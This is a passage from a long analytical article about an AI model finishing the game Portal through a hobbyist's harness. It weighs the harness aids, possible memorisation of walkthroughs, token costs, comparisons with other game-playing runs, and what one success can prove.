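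The comparison mainly covers memory. ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player by design, and OpenAI's tests gave the model each scene as text, so the tests don't measure how much it helps to pause an action game or add coordinates to a picture.

A harness can also help far more than cozyblaze's did. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run its own code in a protected space, and it built small programs for each game. For one maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. The shell was disabled in the *Portal* run, so Astra couldn't write a program to calculate jumps or search for routes, and had to do any such calculation in its own reasoning.

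### Runs that would separate the aids

cozyblaze's published code makes it possible to remove the aids one at a time. The most informative run would leave out the coordinates and the camera angle and keep everything else. There is little doubt that Astra needed the pauses, whereas informed people could reasonably disagree about the coordinates. If the model still finished with a similar number of calls, the objection that the software did its seeing for it would lose most of its force. If it got stuck, the chambers where it did so would show what the coordinates had been doing.

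Results from older versions of cozyblaze's system, which may have lacked the coordinates, can't easily replace this test. Astra had come out only the day before the run, so cozyblaze presumably developed those versions with other models. Any difference in results could come from the coordinates, the better model, or both.

Slowing *Portal* down while the model thinks would be a better test of how much the pauses helped than removing them altogether, because without them the model would almost certainly fail. At one-fiftieth of normal speed, the game would advance only 0.4 seconds during 20 seconds of thought. The experimenter could then raise the speed step by step and see which puzzles the model could no longer solve first. If the early failures all involved timed doors and energy balls, the pauses had mainly replaced quick reactions. Any failures at puzzles where nothing moves would have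 another cause.

To test how much exact input helped, the controller could add a random error of a few degrees to every turn, roughly the error a careful human player might make. To test how much the memory setup helped, cozyblaze could switch Codex back to ordinary compaction. This would probably matter least in the early chambers and most in the escape.

Two further comparisons would keep the setup and change the player. GPT-5.6 Sol could play with the same controller, coordinates and pauses. If it also finished the game, the new model would deserve less of the credit and the software more. People who had never played *Portal* could also try it through the same interface, with small still pictures, columns of numbers and moves typed in advance. They might well find this harder than the ordinary game. In that case, the common assumption that the setup made *Portal* easier would hold for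 a language model, which is slow and measures unreliably, but the same setup might make the game harder for people.

An experimenter could test this without having the model play the whole game each time. The chambers are largely independent, so the tests could start from saved games in five of them, chosen to include a momentum jump, an energy ball, a timed door, some turrets and part of the escape. Each condition would need several attempts, because one failure without the coordinates could be bad luck. The experimenter would need to record both how often the model got through and how many calls it took, since an aid that only saves effort would reduce the number of calls without raising the success rate.

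## Whether the model solved the puzzles or remembered the solutions

None of those experiments would show where the solutions came from, because Astra would start each one with the same training. *Portal* was almost nineteen years old when cozyblaze began the run. Players have written walkthroughs, wiki pages and forum answers for every chamber, and there are transcripts of videos in which people explain each move. A model trained on much of the public web has very probably learned from many of these, and cozyblaze could not remove that knowledge by switching off web search.

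How much the model's prior knowledge of *Portal* matters depends on what it knew. tbreak mentions the game's rooms, mechanics and solutions together when it calls *Portal* a forgiving test, but knowing each would help a player in a different way. A model might know the game's rules, the solution to a particular chamber in words, or even the exact positions and timings needed to carry out that solution.

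### What there was to remember about chamber 17

Chamber 17 is probably the best-known room in the game. GLaDOS gives Chell a cube decorated with pink hearts, the Weighted Companion Cube, and tells her to take care of it. Chell uses it as a shield against energy balls in a corridor, climbs on it to reach a ledge, and leaves it on a floor button while she steers energy balls into sockets. At the end, the exit stays shut until she burns the cube in an incinerator, which a switch opens for a short time. Players found this funny and a little sad, and the cube became a long-running internet joke.

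Astra almost certainly knew the relevant rules before it started, since any description of the game covers them. A person who has read the manual has a similar advantage, and few people would call that cheating. But *Portal* teaches its rules gradually, and in the early chambers discovering a rule is most of the puzzle. Chamber 10, for example, introduces momentum, and a player who already knows that falling into a portal can carry Chell across a gap has little left to discover.

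Astra could also have learned the solution to chamber 17 from text. The description above is nearly a solution, and a walkthrough would add which panels to shoot and in what order. Astra would probably remember this room better than one like chamber 12, because people have written so much more about it. Burning the cube is the step a newcomer is least likely to think of, but GLaDOS tells Chell to do it. If Astra had no sound, as seems likely, it would have had this hint only if captions were on and legible in the screenshots.

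Exact positions and timings are much rarer in writing, but some exist. The input files for tool-assisted speedruns contain precise camera angles and durations, and SourcePauseTool comes from the community that makes these speedruns. A level's source file also lists the position of each switch and socket, in the same units as the coordinates Astra received. A model that had memorised such a list could have compared a socket's position with Chell's and known where to aim before the socket appeared on screen.

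Astra probably didn't reproduce a memorized speedrun. Models best remember information that appeared many times in their training data in different wordings, and a file of coordinates appears in few places. A speedrun's inputs also work only from the exact starting state they were written for. Speedruns finish the game in minutes, often by skipping large parts of the chambers, while Astra took about two hours of game time and thousands of calls.

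Astra very probably learned the game's rules in training and may have learned some of the solutions there too, but it must have worked out most of the angles and timings from screenshots, coordinates and failed attempts. This supports only half of Mark Tyson's argument in Tom's Hardware. Astra did have to map the spaces, at least roughly, but its understanding of the puzzles could have come from a walkthrough.

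### What the session log could show

The published log and recordings are the obvious place to look for signs that Astra remembered solutions. The press coverage quotes no passage in which Astra recites a solution or finds one after several wrong ideas, so it is unknown whether Astra remembered any particular chamber.

Readers may never be able to settle the question completely from the log, because cozyblaze cleaned it before publication and OpenAI does not reveal its models' raw reasoning. When ARC Prize tested Astra, it also could not see the reasoning that the model carried from one request to the next. If Astra recalled a solution in its private reasoning and then sent the right moves, the record of those moves would look the same as if it had solved the puzzle.

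Some passages would still be informative. Astra naming a chamber by its number would mean little, because a lit sign at the entrance displays it. Knowing about something before it came into view would be much stronger evidence of memory, and the end of chamber 19 is a good place to look for this. GLaDOS has promised Chell cake, but the platform Chell is riding carries her around a corner towards a fire. A first-time player has only seconds to find a way out after seeing the flames. If Astra looked for an escape before any screenshot showed the fire, it probably remembered the trap. If it looked only after the flames appeared, it either didn't remember the trap or didn't connect the memory with the place.

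Chamber 17 allows a similar check. The recordings should show whether captions were on. If they were off and Astra took the cube straight to the incinerator, without first trying to carry it out or leave it on something, memory would be the most likely explanation.

Failed attempts need more careful interpretation, because the number of calls doesn't show why they failed. Suppose a momentum jump took thirty calls. Astra may have put its portals on the right surfaces each time and kept missing the ledge, in which case it had the idea from the start. Or it may have looked for a switch and tried a running jump before it thought of using the fall. Astra's average of more than a hundred calls per chamber therefore doesn't establish that it was discovering the solutions, since a model that knew every solution but aimed badly could produce the same average.

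The two hours of active play are just as ambiguous. That is short for a newcomer, which might suggest that Astra knew the answers. But the game was paused while Astra was thinking, so the two hours exclude thinking time, which makes up much of a newcomer's playtime.

An easy way to make the log more useful would be to ask Astra to describe the solution to each chamber without access to the game or the web. A capable model can work out a plausible solution from the rules, so the questions should include details that it couldn't infer, such as the number of turrets in a room or the side the exit is on. The accuracy of the answers could then be compared with the number of calls each chamber took in the log. If Astra needed fewer calls in the chambers it described most accurately, after adjusting for how hard people find each one, memory probably helped. Because there are only about twenty chambers,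 only a strong pattern would be good evidence.

### Games it could not have memorised

Tests on unfamiliar games give a better idea of whether Astra can find solutions for itself. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 from novel games, and the benchmark's main scores come from an unpublished "Semi-Private" set. These games do pass through companies' servers when models are tested on them, so they aren't completely secret, but there should be no walkthroughs for a model to learn from.

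ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings with both of its harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
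| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally scored higher the more it reasoned, although its lowest score came at the low setting rather than with reasoning off. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. This suggests that the weaker scores were mostly due to information Astra lost between moves, and that it could work out new rules well enough when it kept a full record of its own play. The *Portal* run also had OpenAI's memory features, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what Astra could do in the game.

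ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, to provide a human comparison. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't make it easier to beat. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A player who tries everything needs many more actions than one who can predict what a move will do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and Astra's results contradicted that.

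Astra's notes give some idea of what it was working out. In one game, the player uses controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded each control's coordinates and each mechanism's current length, then wrote an ordered plan, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 before retracting another to length 2. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact symbolic models of the game. They contain the rules, a solution and exact positions. A player might know the same things about a *Portal* chamber, but in this game Astra had to find them all by playing.

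ARC Prize also observed that once a leading model understands how one of these games works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. In *Portal*, Astra presumably knew the rules from the start and still needed thousands of calls. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one call can contain many moves, but the contrast suggests that Astra spent most of its calls on seeing and aiming rather than on working out what to do.

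These results make it much more plausible that Astra could have solved *Portal*'s puzzles without remembering the solutions. They don't show that it did, because a player who can work out an answer may still use one it already knows. The ARC games are also two-dimensional, turn-based and deterministic, so Astra never had to judge a distance from a picture or catch an energy ball in flight. It may also have practiced the format, since OpenAI notes that anyone can play 25 of the games online.

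Success on a new puzzle also doesn't show how the model reached the answer. *From Pixels to BFS: High Maze Accuracy Does Not Imply Visual Planning* (2026) tested commercial models on pictures of computer-generated mazes. BFS stands for breadth-first search, which explores every path from the start one step at a time until one reaches the exit. A model that copied a maze into a grid and searched it this way would find the right route without remembering it or spotting it at a glance, as a person might. Astra could similarly have solved puzzles in *Portal* by trial and error, since dying sets the player back only a little and the model had almost a day to keep trying.

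OpenAI offers an example from *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game in which the player climbs a tower and builds up a deck between fights. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating one of the game's daily challenges. The game came out after the cutoff date for the model's training data, so the model can't have learned from a guide to it. The challenge was also randomised, so no guide could have listed the right moves in advance.

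However, *Slay the Spire 2* is a sequel that shares many cards and most of its basic rules with a well-documented first game. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have known roughly how to play without knowing what would happen, much as Astra might on a new *Portal* map. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the win took, or whether the model could search the web. The game is also turn-based and prints each card's effect on the card, so it requires little of the visual judgement that *Portal* does.

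Minecraft is closer to *Portal* in that respect. It is three-dimensional, and although its rules and overall strategy are about as thoroughly documented as any game's, each new world has its own landscape. The evaluation company Vals AI had Astra play for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra got further than any other AI system had. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items, and Astra did little except grow potatoes for several hours.

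In its notes from that game, Astra reminded itself that a tall green thing ahead had turned out to be sugar cane, not a creeper, and that it should stop spending its nights chasing dark pink pixels, which were pigs. Astra must have read a great deal about creepers and pigs, but that didn't ensure it could recognise them on the screen. Vals AI's software may have given Astra a different kind of picture from cozyblaze's, so it may not have made the same mistakes in *Portal*. But the example makes it less likely that a memorised walkthrough alone could have got Astra through the chambers.

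### A test on new and altered maps

New *Portal* maps would combine three-dimensional puzzles, timing and solutions that Astra can't have read, which no game described so far does. Fans have built maps with Valve's free level editor since soon after the game came out. Any map made after Astra's release on 3 September 2026 is newer than its training data. The builder would have to keep the map and its solution private until the test was over, because a later model could otherwise find them on the web or learn them in training.

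OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of the test using flaws from June to August 2026.

Entirely new maps may be harder than Valve's, so altered copies of the original chambers would give a closer comparison. Different alterations would make different kinds of remembered knowledge useless.

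| Version of the chamber | What remembered text could still supply | What Astra would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rules and solution, perhaps some positions | Most angles and timings |
| Mirror image | Rules, and the solution with left and right swapped | All positions and angles |
| Same room, different solution | Rules | Solution, angles and timings |
| New map | Rules | Layout, solution, angles and timings |
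| Portals open only on dark metal | The remaining rules | The changed rule and everything that follows from it |

The version with a different solution would be the most revealing, because a model that relied on memory would make a recognisable mistake. In chamber 17, the builder could add a floor button next to the incinerator, connect it to the exit with *Portal*'s usual trail of small lights, and remove GLaDOS's order to burn the cube. The cube would then have to stay on the button. If Chell burned it anyway, a new one would drop from the ceiling so the test could continue. A player who looks at the room has a good chance of noticing the lights, but one following an old walkthrough would burn the cube, and might burn several before trying anything else.

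One such mistake would not prove much, since a person who had played the original might burn the first cube out of habit. How soon the player abandons the old solution matters more, so the builder would need to alter several chambers, and Astra would need several attempts at each. It would have the same controller, coordinates, pauses and memory features as in cozyblaze's run. Web search and the shell would stay off.

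Two groups of people who have never played *Portal* should also be tested, one on the original chambers and the other on the altered ones. If people need 20% more time for the altered chambers and Astra needs 20% more calls, the alteration probably made the chambers a little harder for everyone. If people need 20% more time but Astra needs three times as many calls, then Astra was getting substantial help from memory in the originals.

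If Astra finished the altered chambers and the new maps about as easily as the originals, it would not need a remembered walkthrough to play *Portal*, and prior exposure would be a much weaker objection. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the experimenter would have to look at what Astra was trying to do. Repeated attempts at Valve's original solution would suggest that it was relying on memory, while sensible new plans that failed because of poor aim would suggest the same trouble with seeing and measuring that probably took up so many calls in the original run.

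## What the run cost in money and time

The tokens in GPT-6 Astra's session, including every screenshot it received and every plan it wrote, cost roughly $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices. Most of that was for resending the session's history to the model. A developer paying by the token would probably have owed more, because part of the run used a faster service at double the price.

### Rebuilding the $571.18

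Hardwareluxx reports that the session used 433.2 million input tokens and 1.6 million output tokens. Of the input tokens, 426.4 million were **cached input**, which OpenAI's servers had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. The other 6.8 million were new. OpenAI's page for the model lists a separate price for each kind of token.

| Kind of token | Millions | Price per million | Cost |
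|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.8 | $10 | $68.00 |
| Cached input | 426.4 | $1 | $426.40 |
| Output | 1.6 | $50 | $80.00 |
| Total | 434.8 | | $574.40 |

The result is $3.22, or about half a percent, above the reported figure. Rounding could explain nearly all of the difference. For example, if the true output was 1.55 million tokens, the result would be $2.50 lower. The reported figure was almost certainly calculated by the same kind of multiplication.

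The cost figure seems to leave out one small charge. When OpenAI's servers save new input for reuse, developers pay $12.50 per million tokens instead of $10, which would add up to $17 here. Codex doesn't charge for saving input, according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, and that may be why the charge is missing.

### Why nearly all the input was old

Resending the history with every call adds up quickly. Suppose each call adds 2,500 tokens, about the average in this run. The first call sends 2,500 tokens, the second 5,000 and the hundredth 250,000. Together the hundred calls send about 12.6 million tokens, although only 250,000 of them were ever new. For *n* calls that each add *k* tokens, the total is roughly

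total input ≈ k × n² / 2

so twice as many calls means four times as much input, unless something shortens the history.

Caching makes this affordable. As a model reads, it calculates an intermediate result for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the servers can keep the results for the beginning of a prompt. If the next prompt starts exactly the same way, the servers reuse them and calculate only the new part, but the model still takes the whole history into account.

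The discount applies only to the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier prompt from the first token onwards. An agent that only adds text to the end keeps the discount on what came before, but putting the current time at the top of every prompt would lose it on everything below. Dropping the oldest messages to save space also changes the beginning, so it can raise the bill as well as lose information.

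Under OpenAI's developer terms, saved results last at least 30 minutes by default, and each reuse extends that time. Astra made a call every 26 seconds on average, so the results should rarely have expired during normal play. They may have expired during the outage, but reprocessing a 250,000-token history would have cost only $2.50.

In the *Portal* run, 98.4% of the input came from the cache. At the full input price, the same session would have cost about $4,400.

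The totals also suggest that Codex let the history grow to around 260,000 tokens before starting a new window. An average call sent 130,000 input tokens, which would be half the limit if the history repeatedly started almost empty and grew steadily. Filling Astra's 1.05-million-token context window each time would have produced a much higher average. On this estimate, Codex started a new window about thirty times, or once every hundred calls, so the model's notes probably mattered in ordinary chambers as well as in the long escape. The estimate also assumes that each tool call came from a separate request to the model.

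Those fresh starts saved a great deal of money. If the history had grown for all 3,336 calls, the harness would have sent almost 14 billion tokens, which would have cost about $14,000 even with every old token billed at the cached rate. No model could have accepted the later prompts anyway, since the last would have been over eight million tokens long.

### The missing Fast mode charge

After the outage, the session continued in Fast mode, where every rate for Astra is twice the Standard one. Cached-input discounts still apply, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. The whole run would have cost about $1,149 in Fast mode. Even if only a tenth of the usage came after the switch, the total would have been about $632.

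The reported figure is too low to include more than a very small amount of such a charge. Either the switch came very near the end, or the calculation applied Standard prices to everything. The second seems more likely, because a program that only counts tokens doesn't record how fast the service delivered them. The true API price would then be between $574 and $1,149, or about $862 if half the usage came after the outage. The published log may show when the switch happened, which would allow a better estimate.

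OpenAI also charges API customers double the input rates and one and a half times the output rate for prompts above 272,000 input tokens. The estimated limit of 260,000 tokens is just below that, so the surcharge may never have applied, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

### An average call

The run made 3,336 calls to the model. The average call cost 17 cents and used 130,000 input tokens and 480 output tokens. It took 26 seconds, about two of which were gameplay.

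Of the 17 cents, nearly 13 paid for rereading old material. New input cost two cents and output a little more than two. With no history to resend, the same number of calls would have cost about $148, so the number of calls, which Infobae gives as the reason for the expense, explains only part of it.

On average, the harness resent each new token about fifty times before the history restarted. A 1,000-token screenshot would therefore cost one cent when first sent and another five cents over later calls. Any cost estimate for larger or more frequent screenshots would have to include this resending.

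*Portal* was running for only about 8% of the session. The rest of the time, it stood still while the model read, reasoned and wrote, while the software passed messages, or while OpenAI's service was down. The 26 seconds is an unreliable guide to the model's speed because the length of the outage is unknown. If the service was down for four hours, the average wait during normal operation was about 19 seconds rather than 23.

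The average of 480 output tokens per call, or about 360 words, is surprisingly low for a model on its highest reasoning setting, because it includes both the reasoning and the action plan. Many calls were probably small corrections that needed little thought, while a few difficult ones used far more tokens, but the average doesn't show how much the calls varied.

### Three prices for one run

The $571.18 is an API-equivalent price, which is what a developer would pay if OpenAI charged for the run by the token. It is the right starting point for a company estimating the cost of building a product on Astra, though the Fast mode problem still applies.

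cozyblaze did not receive a bill for that amount. As Tom's Hardware and Rocky both report, a $200 monthly Codex Pro subscription covered the usage. A subscription buys an allowance instead of a number of tokens. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Pro from $100 a month and offered five or twenty times the usage limits of the cheaper Plus plan. At Astra's launch, OpenAI included the model in existing allowances and let subscribers buy credits if they ran out.

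The run cost cozyblaze $200 if they bought a month of Pro only to play *Portal*, and nothing extra if they already had the subscription for programming. In the second case, the run still used allowance that could have gone to other work, probably a large amount. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, so at list prices this session used as much as an average developer does in about three to six months.

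The third price is what OpenAI spent on processors, electricity and everything else needed to serve the run. Nobody outside the company knows that figure. The list price includes an unknown profit margin, and a flat subscription can lose money on heavy users and make it up on light ones. OpenAI may have spent more than $200 on this session or much less, so the run can't show whether many people could use agents this way at subscription prices.

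### A day against a few hours

Assuming a newcomer needs four to six hours to finish *Portal*, Astra took roughly four to six times as long. Astra's time includes the outage, since anyone waiting for the job to finish would have had to wait through it.

The edited video's two hours can't be fairly compared with newcomers' full playing times, because the video leaves out the time spent thinking. Comparing movement alone would require filming newcomers and cutting the time they spent standing still. Their edited footage might also run under two hours.

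A person who finished Portal in five hours would have to charge about $114 an hour to cost as much as the run did at API prices. That rate is high for routine office work but not for specialist work. Astra took a day but needed very little human attention. A company that leaves a job running overnight may not mind if it takes 24 hours, unless an employee has to check on it throughout.

### What would make a run cheaper or faster

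Making half as many calls with the same average history would halve the bill and about halve the waiting. Astra seems to have had room to do this by making longer plans, since its plans were far shorter than the controller allowed. But mistakes would be more wasteful with longer plans. If the player walks into toxic liquid after three seconds, the rest of the plan is useless.

If Codex had started afresh twice as often, the average history would have been half as long and the cached input would have cost about $213 less, but the run would not have been much faster. The model would also have had to rely on its notes more often. If the notes lacked a detail, it could have repeated the same bad jump, which might have used up the saving.

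Halving the output by using less reasoning would save only $40 directly, but it could remove hours of waiting. OpenAI's developer guide describes how to change the reasoning level during a session without losing the cache. A harness could use a low level while Chell walks down a corridor and raise it when she enters a new chamber. It would need a reliable way to distinguish these situations, because a corridor in the escape may also be a puzzle.

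Paying for a faster service would not have shortened the two hours of play. In Fast mode from start to finish, the run might have taken about 13 hours if everything else had gone twice as fast. OpenAI also sells a quicker service, Ultrafast, at six times the Standard rate for Astra, which would bring the total to about $3,450.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists a 40% discount on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for eligible background requests that may take up to eight hours. *Portal* would stay frozen during each wait, but the calls couldn't run at the same time because each depends on the result of the one before. If all 3,336 calls took the full eight hours, the run would take about three years.

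Using a cheaper model would save the most. OpenAI has released several since the run, and its Codex rate card lists their prices in credits. GPT-6 Astra's prices work out at 25 credits to the dollar, so the others can be converted at the same rate. The last column shows what the *Portal* session would have cost on each model with the same number of tokens.

| Model | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Same session |
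|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $574 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $289 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $72 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 | $36 |

The same run would cost half as much on GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its prices for new input and output are only a fifth lower. Most of the saving comes from cached input, which OpenAI now sells for a twentieth of the price of new input instead of a tenth. This helps a long session much more than a short question, because a long session keeps resending its history.

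Sol and Terra are less expensive models, so it is less certain that they could finish the game. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra in performance and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for visual reasoning and precise computer use, both of which *Portal* requires. But a weaker model might miss more jumps and need more calls, or get stuck in a chamber and never finish. With the same average history, Sol could make almost eight times as many calls as Astra did for the same cost. At Astra's pace, those calls would take about eight days.

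## Whether finishing Portal shows a general game player

A cheaper run would still cover only one game, while the goal that cozyblaze recalled on X was for one agent to solve a wide variety of games. OpenAI (2016) announced that goal on 20 June 2016 in *OpenAI technical goals*, a short post signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It was the last of four goals, after a way to measure progress, a household robot and an agent that understands language.

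OpenAI planned to combine games, robotics problems and language tasks into one large test with a shared format for observations and actions. A single agent could then run in any of them, and its score would depend on how well it achieved its user's goal. OpenAI's fourth goal was an agent that could solve any game in the first version of this test.

By that standard, the *Portal* run is only one of the many results OpenAI had in mind. Astra achieved its user's goal, but it used a controller built for this game, while the 2016 plan called for one interface that worked everywhere.

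### From one game to many

Game-playing systems of that period struggled to use what they learned in one game to play another. In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which an agent could practise many games and websites by watching the screen and sending inputs. bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents "don't carry their experience along with them to new tasks". Each agent started from scratch and pressed buttons at random over tens of millions of trials, gradually repeating whatever earned a reward. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI hoped Universe would lead to agents that could apply what they had learned in one setting to another.

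OpenAI's most famous game result came from a system trained on only one game. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the professional team OG in two straight matches of the team game *Dota 2*. The second took less than 20 minutes, according to Quartz's *OpenAI bots just trounced pro players of “Dota 2.” Now what?*. OpenAI Five played *Dota 2* far better than Astra played *Portal*, and did so in real time against people who were trying to beat it, but it could not have solved a *Portal* test chamber.

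Astra's strengths are almost the reverse. It plays slowly and often has to correct itself, but it starts a game already able to read signs, recognise a button and guess what a locked door is for. In 2016 OpenAI described the problem of agents that begin each task knowing nothing, which hardly applies to Astra. This is a good reason to link the *Portal* run to the old goal, though other general models had already finished other games.

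### Pokémon, cards and word blocks

The earliest attempts on record failed. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 35,000 actions on a small part of *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves and battles with captured creatures. *Research Notes*, an account of trying Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the same game, called the models' vision of it "Really Bad". It said Claude might need 50,000 steps, or about $1,500, to get through one early cave, which the writer did not want to pay for.

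Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, *Pokémon Blue*, in May 2025, after 406 hours. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reports that a software engineer known as Joel Z, who had no connection with Google, ran the attempt. Joel Z's harness gave Gemini more help than Claude's harness gave Claude. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, lists the aids removed for a later Gemini run: a small map, helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, and data on which tiles the character could walk on. Without them, Gemini finished the game again in 2026, although it could still write its own programs to find routes.

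OpenAI's o3 finished *Pokémon Red* next, and GPT-5 then did so in about a third as many steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* notes that only months earlier, Claude and Gemini had been competing to finish the game at all.

Claude didn't finish Pokémon until May 2026, and its earlier failures are more informative than its final success. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in an office tower because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. It spent more than 50,000 steps there, after taking only 29,000 to reach the building. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The cave's puzzles require pushing boulders onto switches, and the model couldn't make out the switches. One commenter who had followed the run thought the model did see them but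 dismissed them as decoration. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game, though the post calls the model only a modest improvement on 4.6.

Whether a model finishes a long game can therefore depend on a single obstacle. Opus 4.6 had nearly all the abilities it needed, and would have looked like a complete success in a game without boulder switches. *Portal* evidently contained nothing that stopped Astra permanently. Another game might contain such an obstacle even if people find it no harder than *Portal*, and nobody would know until the model reached it.

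By the summer of 2026, the best models could manage with much simpler software. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, from images alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the card game *Slay the Spire* using Codex's general ability to operate a computer. In Quesma's tests, which gave each model one attempt per level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least the first stages of *Baba Is You*.

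"From images alone" describes only what the harness supplied, and the model can also use what it already knows about the game. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze repeated Fable 5's setup and read the model's reasoning. Early in the game, the player has to collect a parcel. The model had written down the city to visit, the person to talk to and the item to collect 141 turns before it received the parcel.

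### What Portal adds and what it lacks

*Portal* requires skills that none of these games test. The table compares what each game requires of a player when no harness pauses it.

| Game | Space | Aiming | Waits for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Red* and *FireRed* | Flat grid | No | Almost always |
| *Slay the Spire* | None, only cards and a route map | No | Yes |
| *Baba Is You* | Flat grid | No | Yes |
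| *Portal* | Continuous, three-dimensional | Yes | No |

In a grid-based game, a position is a pair of whole numbers, and pressing right four times moves the character four tiles unless something is in the way. A route that worked once will work again, so the player can save it in notes. In *Portal*, Chell can stand anywhere on a floor and face any direction, so a plan that worked from one spot may fail half a step away. Small aiming errors carry over into the next jump, and the player has to predict where moving objects will be.

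Astra's success in *Portal* therefore adds something to the record that another Pokémon run would not. It also gives some support to Notebookcheck's view that the run is a step towards a universal game player, since such a player would need to handle space and physics.

The enemies in *Portal* don't adapt to the player as human opponents can. The turrets and rocket launcher follow fixed routines, and in cozyblaze's setup they stopped whenever Astra was thinking. OG's players, by contrast, could study what OpenAI Five did and change their tactics during a match.

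*Portal* also always gives the player a next thing to do. Every chamber has one exit, and Valve arranged the chambers so that each prepares the player for later ones. An open-ended game leaves players to choose their own goals and live with the consequences for days. Astra had to do this in Vals AI's *Minecraft* test and ended up farming potatoes for hours, so a model that can finish one three-dimensional game can evidently still get sidetracked in another.

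### How much one success can prove

cozyblaze published one complete run with Astra. Suppose that, with this setup, Astra has some fixed probability *p* of finishing *Portal*. A single success proves that *p* isn't zero but excludes very little else. If *p* were only 10%, one attempt in ten would still end with the credits.

A common statistical standard rejects only those values of *p* that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. After one success in one attempt, *p* could be anything from 5% to 100%. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the lower limit would be

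p = 0.05^(1/n)

which is 55% after five attempts and 74% after ten. A few repeats would say far more about Astra's reliability than any amount of detail about the first run.

Successes are also more likely than failures to become news. If ten hobbyists each had a 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anyone who finished would post a video, and most of the others would probably post nothing. cozyblaze had worked on earlier versions of the system, and the number of attempts that stalled before this one is unknown.

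The run is better evidence about individual chambers than about the whole game, because Astra had to get through twenty numbered chambers in a row to finish. If it had a 20% chance of getting permanently stuck in each one, it would have completed all twenty only about 1% of the time. For a full run to have had at least a 5% chance of success, Astra's chance of getting through a typical chamber must have been at least 86%. This treats the chambers as separate trials of equal difficulty, which they aren't quite. Still, the run is reasonable evidence that Astra can get through most chambers like these if it has enough time. It is poor evidence that Astra would finish the game again, because an 86% chance per chamber gives only a 5% chance of completing all twenty.

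Repeat runs would settle this, and cozyblaze's code is public. But as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a second run of *Portal* or an attempt at *Portal 2*, with Astra or any other model. People may have tried and failed, but it is equally possible that few wanted to spend a day and a large part of their subscription on a feat that had already made headlines.

### Why the runs can't be ranked

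Astra made 3,336 calls in *Portal*, and GPT-5 took 6,470 steps in *Pokémon Red*. These counts don't show that Astra was about twice as efficient or that *Portal* was about half as hard, because one call in cozyblaze's setup could contain up to 1,000 moves, and the designer of each harness decides what counts as a step.

The same problem arises even when the game and the company stay the same. For Opus 4.7's run, David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who maintains Claude's harness, added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and saving screenshots. Claude could also queue more button presses in one turn than before. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it used fewer steps. Hershey had removed some help over time, including a second copy of Claude that reviewed the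 first one's play, so the harness had become stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

Several readers of the post asked whether anyone had tried the older models with the newer harness. Someone replied that Pokémon takes too long and costs too much for that kind of test. The harness can have a very large effect, as ARC Prize found when it tested Astra with two different ones. A gap between two models with different harnesses could come entirely from the harnesses.

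The software differences also affect whether Astra counts as "a single agent". It does if the agent is just the model, since the same model has played *Portal*, *Minecraft* and the ARC games. If the agent includes the harness, as in OpenAI's plan for a common interface, a different agent played each of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's win in *Slay the Spire* is closer to the original plan in this respect, because nobody had to build a special controller for that game.

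### Agents that act in real time

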